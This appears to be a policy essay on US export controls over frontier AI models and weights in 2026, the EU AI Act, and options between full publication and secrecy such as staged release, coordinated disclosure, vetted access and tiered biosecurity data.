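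The same essay suggests that Anthropic had another defence in the exemption for published software, because Fable 5 was so widely available. This defence seems weaker. The public could use the model but couldn't obtain it, and Anthropic limited what customers could do with it. The two defences also conflict, because if hosted access doesn't release the model, then offering that access to everyone doesn't publish it. The exemption would matter only if the government won its argument that hosted access does release the model. Anthropic could then say that it had released Fable 5 to the whole world on 9 June, three days before anyone told it to stop, though the government would answer that "published" means free of restrictions on passing the material on.

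### Military intelligence and a worldwide rule

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, section 744.22 of the export rules, lets BIS require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

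Mondaq accepts that the finding of risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. A foreign intelligence service would want such a tool. But there was no precedent for using a provision about certain countries to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Legion, a legal-technology company that later sued, had Canadian programmers who used Fable 5 to build tools for lawyers.

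The government could answer that a rule limited to listed countries would be useless, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in a Canadian's name and Anthropic has admitted that it couldn't reliably check who its users were. This is a real problem, but the actual order has it too. The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, and an officer who can pose as a Canadian can also pose as an American. The order kept the models from such an officer only because Anthropic went further than the letter required and shut out Americans too.

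On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. In their letter, published as Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether the department had judged all models by one standard. They asked, finally, whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. If it had not, that procedural failure weakens the second ground regardless of what the models can do.

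### The government's best case, and Legion's lawsuit

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein judged the legal authority "plausible" and the facts "murky". A good case for the government would start with the purpose of the 2018 Act, which is to keep strategically important capabilities from adversaries. Congress wrote the Act's provision on emerging technology in broad terms, and it has long let BIS define exports to include deemed exports. The advisory opinions dealt with ordinary business software. Someone who uses an accounting program remotely learns nothing that its makers need to protect, but a spy who asks Mythos 5 for the flaws in a power company's software gets dangerous information without holding the weights. An agency may also change its reading of a rule if it explains why, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

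A court could accept this account of the Act's purpose and still find the order unlawful, because the Act and its rules cover items that people send or release. The government is in effect arguing that they should cover services too. Treasury's sanctions already restrict certain cloud-based services for Russia, but under a different statute. That statute also forbids controls on "informational materials", and the 2018 Act has no such limit. Harvard Law Review describes the result as a checkerboard in which no single regime directly supports the June order.

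The government's claim is therefore reasonable for weights, doubtful for hosted access, and weakest for a worldwide ban based on a provision about military intelligence. An article in War on the Rocks argued that even if the technical case was sound, officials still needed a structured process for testing the evidence and choosing a proportionate remedy.

Legion sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The company told the court that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it asks the court to set the order aside and stop its enforcement, arguing in part that the department exceeded its powers under the statute. It also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, but this argument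 will help only if the court applies a limit from a law that Lutnick didn't cite.

A week later the department lifted the controls, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion's best reply would be that the department stopped voluntarily and could start again. Lutnick had written on 26 June that he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. No ruling on the merits is publicly known. Until a court rules, other developers have to plan as though the department might send them a similar letter.

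### The November rule on chips

The rule that abolished 4E091 in November 2026 also introduced controls on "remote access", which makes it easy to confuse with the dispute over Fable 5. The title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds to the confusion, because the "super intelligence" technology is chips and servers.

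The rule is aimed at Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips and rent time on them in another country instead. Anyone who exports or transfers such chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips together reach that total. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work across several buildings.

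Legally, this is a control on the use of hardware. A chip is clearly an item and shipping one abroad is an export, so BIS didn't have to claim that a customer who sends a question to a server has imported anything. If a data centre already has the chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer, that change of use can also require a licence, even though nothing has been shipped. The law firm calls some of the government's assertions about earlier arrangements of this kind contestable.

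| What the foreign customer gets | Position under US export rules after November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private weights | No category of their own; a letter can impose a licence |
| Published weights | Free |
| Answers from a hosted model | Disputed; BIS's older advice points to no licence |
| Large amounts of rented computing power | The data centre's chips need a licence if the customer's headquarters are in China, Macau or another embargoed country |

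### The dispute over open weights

While the department was restricting a hosted model from an American company, Chinese developers kept releasing models that anyone could download. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in mid-June. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, judged it about equal to a US model released six months earlier. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the full weights by the 27th. National Law Review reports that Chinese models by then handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many different models. At a summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, this would harm American AI companies as well as their customers.

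Some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions aimed at Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions. Companies campaigned against such restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea, but objected that the campaign had gone too far. It argued that open models also pose foreseeable risks in everyday use, so their developers should have to reduce those risks as the developers of closed models do.

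Export law is poorly suited to keeping a foreign model out of the United States, because the weights of a Chinese model, for example, start in China and Americans download them. A power over imports would fit better, and the United States has one in an executive order on foreign information technology. Harvard Law Review found that same order unsuitable for the Anthropic case because it concerns imports.

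The argument over American open models is different, because the government could in principle act before the weights leave the country. A piece in Just Security argues against doing so. It says that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model themselves, so they will build on open ones. If American developers stop releasing weights, those users will turn to Chinese models, and China's own progress will probably not slow. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours a mixture of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely, and would drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. It responds to a critic who argued that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models.

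These arguments are strongest while comparable Chinese weights remain available. If an American developer trained an open model well ahead of any other, withholding its weights would deny foreign users something they couldn't get elsewhere. The Corson panel said in 1982 that a restriction makes sense only if nobody else is likely to supply the same thing, and that condition still seems right.

China may also restrict exports of model weights and training data. Its commerce ministry has reportedly discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, although President Xi renewed the country's commitment to open-source AI at about the same time. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets a later proposal for export controls as Beijing's way of showing that it can stop these exports, but thinks it isn't doing so now.

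Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between these camps. He argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The existing rules offer two candidates, both before publication. The November rule applies to training, because training a leading model takes a great many chips, which officials can count and trace. 4E091 would have applied to private weights, which sit on a few companies' servers until someone sends them abroad or steals them. After publication, a government can still regulate companies that host an open model for customers, but not a person who runs it on a private computer.

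The remaining option is for officials to control weights at release by requiring developers to get a licence before posting them. That requirement might be a prior restraint on speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building constitutional safeguards into any such licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

### Where the European Union draws the line

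The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates safety rather than exports, but it also distinguishes research from products. It exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it is placed on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's preamble lists downloads and API access among the ways to do this. European regulators therefore don't need to decide whether a user in Paris has received the model itself or only its answers.

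The EU's AI Act gives open models only a limited exemption. Providers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, are excused from some of the duties to document it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then also evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

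For a model whose training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the European and American lines come out almost as opposites.

| What the company does | Category 4E091 (never enforced) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model only for its own research | No licence, unless foreigners get the weights | Outside the Act |
| Sells hosted access in Europe | Not covered | Full duties |
| Posts the weights for anyone, including Europeans | Free | Full duties |

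The difference comes from each law's purpose. Export control is meant to keep something from particular people, so it has no purpose once everybody has it. A safety law is meant to protect the people a product may affect, and wide release increases their number. The European approach suits open weights better, since giving a model away doesn't make it safer. But it does little to regulate a powerful model that stays inside the company. This is probably the case with OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model. Anyone in Europe can read the 722 manuscripts it produced, but OpenAI has not supplied the model to anyone there.

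## What lies between full publication and secrecy?

Researchers who think full publication is too risky can release a result in stages, or tell the people who can fix a problem before telling everyone else. They can let outsiders use a model without handing over its weights, and limit who can use it. They can also publish a paper and restrict access only to its most dangerous data. Each option leaves something unpublished, at least for a while, and US export law can penalise researchers for that.

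### Staged release: GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the trained model because it feared malicious uses, and would release a much smaller model as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". According to MIT Technology Review, the company did not start calling this a "staged release" until May.

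| 2019 | Size of the model released (parameters) | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper, without the training data |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for the largest model's text |

OpenAI alone decided when to release the next larger model. Four research groups, at Cornell, Oregon, Texas and the Middlebury Institute, could study the larger models before their public release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that agreeing on terms with partners took extensive negotiation.

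The Cornell group asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of ten. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last step up in size made little difference to readers. OpenAI counted this as a reason to release the largest model. The Middlebury group found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also watched online forums and saw people discussing misuse, but found no sign that they were building anything. It admitted that it couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

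OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's texts, which the company considered too low a rate to rely on the detector alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human posts, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

Critics objected that others could easily build the same model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. One replicator, Connor Leahy in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Later that month two master's students at Brown University published theirs. They had no previous experience with language models and adapted code from Grover, the fake-news model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the computing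 cost about $50,000, which Google donated. They argued that OpenAI's strategy made sense only if the model was hard to replicate, and that people needed such models to detect the text they produced.

Anyone could therefore download a model of the same size, with similar scores on most tests, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated groups could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did. They expected staging to hinder mainly people with few or moderate skills, such as spammers. Needing $50,000 and some programming may well have put off a spammer. But the lack of visible misuse doesn't establish that the delay helped, because few people may have wanted to misuse GPT-2 in the first place.

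The delay had one unplanned benefit for outside checking. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so the Brown students built and published a substitute, OpenWebText. Four years later, people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Staged release also depends on good security. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a server and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the server access began.

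### Coordinated disclosure: a flaw in Windows

OpenAI hoped that society would adapt to GPT-2 during the delay, but nobody in particular was responsible for making that happen. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the program's maker is usually responsible for fixing it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when the deadline passes or the repair is out.

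In October 2014 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 to Microsoft. It gave Microsoft 90 days to repair the flaw before Google would publish the details. Microsoft planned to release the repair in February. When Google refused to extend the deadline, Microsoft moved the release forward to 13 January, the date of its regular monthly update, and asked Google to wait until then. Google published on 11 January. Microsoft complained that Google had put Microsoft's customers at risk by refusing to wait two more days. Google soon introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that have scheduled a repair.

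Both companies had a point. The deadline got the flaw repaired about a month sooner, which a request without a deadline probably wouldn't have done. But refusing to wait the last two days achieved nothing, since the repair was already scheduled. The finder controls publication throughout, and the maker can only ask for more time. Outsiders have to wait, but afterwards they can check everything, including whether the repair works.

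The Partnership on AI considered whether AI researchers could adopt the practice and found that they often wouldn't know whom to tell. Realistic fake video, for example, exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to notify. Researchers could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but someone would have to check that those people really do that work. Even asking whom to tell might reveal that the dangerous method exists.

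### Structured access: GPT-3

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, who had worked with Allan Dafoe on when publication helps attackers more than defenders, proposed that developers let people use or study a model without giving them a copy. The developer limits what people can do with the model and prevents them from getting around those limits by altering or reconstructing it. Keeping the weights on its own server helps the developer do both.

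A licence attached to downloadable weights is a much weaker control. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used them anyway.

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an online interface. Programmers applied for access, and OpenAI decided whom to admit and for what purposes. OpenAI said it could respond to misuse more easily this way than after an open release, and that it needed revenue to pay for its research. It kept a waiting list until November 2021.

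Outsiders can test a hosted model's answers only while the developer keeps that version running. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that writes code. Around a hundred academic papers had relied on Codex, and nobody could have repeated their experiments without it. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept it available to them. A developer can also put filters between the user and the model, so a researcher may be measuring the filters without knowing it.

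People who download weights can keep the same version forever, if they can afford to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at full precision took at least $300,000 worth of graphics chips, whereas a hosting company charged $5 per million units of text sent to it. A researcher with a small grant can therefore check more through hosted access than with a free copy of the weights, but only on questions that the model's answers can settle. Studying how the model produces those answers requires access to its inner workings. Shevlane's proposal allows for such study too, but the developer has to build the means for it and agree to each use.

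### Vetted access: Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is structured access for a much smaller group. It lets some 200 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. They need a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets, because one that refuses to look for ways into a computer is of little use to them.

Anthropic can close a user's account, but it can't take back knowledge of a flaw the user has already found. Users have to report their findings to the software's maintainers, so vetted access leads to coordinated disclosure, a practice that developed when people found flaws a few at a time. If researchers reported all 588 of the new Linux flaws that OpenAI credits to GPT-6 Cyber on one day, with a 90-day deadline, the maintainers would have to repair more than six a day. Researchers could set a longer deadline for the less serious flaws, but attackers with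 a similar model might exploit those flaws before they are repaired.

Admitting more users helps more defenders but makes it more likely that at least one user is careless or dishonest. Solaiman and colleagues described this trade-off for GPT-2's partners in 2019. If each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 18 per cent with 200 users and over 99 per cent with 5,000. OpenAI, which admitted thousands of individuals to its scheme for GPT-5.4-Cyber, should therefore expect attackers to gain access to some accounts, and it needs to notice quickly when they do. This is easier when the developer hosts the model than when it gives users a file, because it can see the requests made from each account.

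A developer that chooses who gets early access to its model also chooses who can audit it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice instead. Auditors would then worry less about losing access over an unflattering finding. The board would have to vet people, which takes time and money. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting each person once for several models, as some genetics databases do.

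### Tiered data: AI and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues found that AI could disguise a toxin's genetic code so that nearly all versions passed the screening. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute their paper on the finding, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

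The team took his advice. They first worked with the makers of screening software to repair it, much as Project Zero would have done with Microsoft. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* two years after the workshop. Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code.

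Researchers who want that material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they will use it for. Biosecurity experts review the request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality and receive only the tier they need. IBBIS can also release material to everyone once the danger has passed. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and that, to the team's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access of this kind before.

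In 2012 the plan to publish shortened bird flu papers collapsed partly because nobody had a way to decide who should receive the full versions. Wittmann and colleagues arranged this before they published. IBBIS makes the decision instead of the authors and their employer, who might be tempted to refuse a critic. Approved scientists can try to reproduce the work, but other readers have to trust that the right people have done so. Once IBBIS has sent someone a file, only their agreement with IBBIS prevents them from passing it on.

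### Grading data before anyone trains on it

Several proposals from 2026 would extend this approach from one paper to whole classes of data and tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels. The vast majority would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover data that could teach an AI model progressively more about how viruses infect, spread and evade defences. Controls would apply to newly created data before it becomes generally available to AI developers.

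Some evidence suggests that withholding such data weakens a model. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it improved again. Anyone with the data and the weights can therefore undo the precaution. But if the most dangerous data are hard to get, a developer can release weights with less risk, so restricting one part of a project may allow more openness about another.

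The classification is based on the assumption that a model needs data about a property of a virus to predict that property. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can predict more dangerous properties in the same way, the levels would restrict the wrong data.

For the highest levels, they recommend trusted research environments, which medical researchers already use for patients' records. Scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results may leave. Some of these systems publish a log of every job, so outsiders can see what the users did without seeing the data. The weights of any model trained there on highly dangerous data would have to stay inside too. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for very large training runs.

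*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026) also proposes narrow restrictions that governments would regularly reassess. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, instead grades the tools and gives criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposes one set of tiers for all US federal biological data to replace the agencies' incompatible agreements. A single set would spare researchers from applying under several systems, but an error in it would affect every agency.

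*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers how such levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide when an outbreak is significant. Scientists posted the first coronavirus genome on 11 January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January. A genome alone would only be at level 1, but an exemption for higher-level data that waited for the declaration would have come 19 days after the genome was posted.

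### Why caution can bring controls

Suppose a US university team has produced data on a subject listed on the Commerce Control List, and nobody has restricted its right to publish. If the team posts the data online, the data count as published, and export control no longer applies. If the team instead sends the data to 20 vetted laboratories that promise not to pass them on, the data do not count as published, because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows no restrictions on further dissemination.

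Under Note 2 to section 734.8(a), the exclusion for fundamental research ends once the team decides to keep the results restricted. The note makes no exception for decisions based on safety. The team may then need a licence to send the data to a vetted laboratory in Canada or to show them to a foreign student in its own laboratory, although it could have published them without one.

Unlisted technology usually needs no licence, but results that scientists hold back as dangerous are more likely than others to be on the list. In 2012, for example, foreign experts needed licences to read the bird flu papers.

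Export controls affect the five arrangements differently. It is disputed whether giving access to a hosted model is an export. The model that GPT-2's partners received was probably not on a control list, so its transfer would have needed no licence. Files sent to chosen readers in several countries, as under tiered data, are the most exposed to the controls. Material that a US researcher deposits with IBBIS leaves the US for Geneva and may then leave Switzerland for an approved reader. Whether any of the Wittmann team's material needed a licence depends on how the rules classify it.

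This result is partly reasonable, because the government has an interest in who receives dangerous information, and a private body may vet recipients poorly. But under the export rules, the government has no say if the team gives the information to everybody, which is hard to defend. A team that wants to avoid paperwork has a reason to publish too much, or to share nothing with foreign colleagues who could have helped.

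### Ways out, and their weaknesses

The team could commit to publishing later. Section 734.7 treats a manuscript or dataset as published when its authors send it to researchers doing fundamental research, provided they intend to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it. A written plan with a date would support that intention, but a promise to publish only when it is safe wouldn't clearly commit the team to publishing. Even with a date, the rules explicitly allow a temporary delay only for patent review, so an official could treat a delay for safety as a decision to restrict the data. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers raises the same doubt, though its reason is commercial. A fixed date also suits research on a software flaw better than research on a virus, because the software's maker can repair the flaw by then.

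The team could also voluntarily submit the work for government review. Under Note 2 to section 734.8(b), the work keeps the exclusion if the team then follows the outcome. This might cover a release to vetted readers that officials had approved, but elsewhere the section requires that researchers be free to publish without restriction. The protection also seems to begin only with the release, so the work's status in the months before is uncertain. And the team would have given officials influence over publication that the First Amendment might otherwise have denied them.

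A trusted research environment, where a foreign scientist can run code on data she never sees, might also avoid the problem. Sharing counts as a release only if it reveals the technology, so running her code may not release the data to her. But the checked results she receives might themselves be controlled technology, and many scientists need to look at the data to understand an odd result.

The remaining option is a safe harbour, a rule that sharing research on certain terms doesn't bring it under control. One already exists for software flaws. When the Commerce Department tightened its rules on hacking tools in 2021, it exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure", meaning communication about a flaw with those responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair. A researcher in Ohio can therefore explain a flaw to the German company that makes the software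 without working out whether the explanation is on the control list. The exemption is easy to apply because its purpose is narrow and its recipients are easy to identify.

A similar rule could cover dangerous data that an independent custodian such as IBBIS holds and shares with approved scientists. Officials would have to decide which custodians qualify, and if they also insisted on approving each reader, the safe harbour would in effect become a licence. Companies might try to call their paying customers "vetted readers". The Partnership on AI has warned that a developer could use a policy of responsible publication to protect its intellectual property. The rule could exclude schemes run for profit and require reasons for each refusal, which would prevent the most obvious abuses. But it couldn't bind other countries. A Dutch virologist who sent data to IBBIS in Geneva would still have to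 ask the Dutch government for permission, even if the US government had no objection.

Of these options, a safe harbour with an independent custodian seems most promising for data that may stay dangerous for years. A plan to publish on a set date is simpler for results whose danger will pass, though the Commerce Department would need to confirm that it accepts delays for safety.

| Arrangement and case | Intended audience | Who can delay or stop release | Reversibility | What outsiders can check |
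|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release: GPT-2 | Everyone, one size at a time; four partners earlier | The developer, until someone replicates the model | It can cancel later stages but can't recall weights | The sizes already released |
| Coordinated disclosure: Windows flaw | The software's maker, then everyone | The finder; the maker can ask for time | None after publication | The flaw and the repair, after publication |
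| Structured access: GPT-3 | Approved applicants, later the wider public | The developer | It can end access but can't recall answers | The model's answers, while that version runs |
| Vetted access: Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | The developer, for some users with the government | It can end access but can't recall flaws already found | Individual flaws, but not the rate of false alarms |
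| Tiered data: Wittmann and colleagues | Everyone for the paper; approved scientists for the rest | IBBIS and its reviewers | IBBIS can refuse new requests but can't recall files | The paper's argument; approved scientists can also test the data and code |
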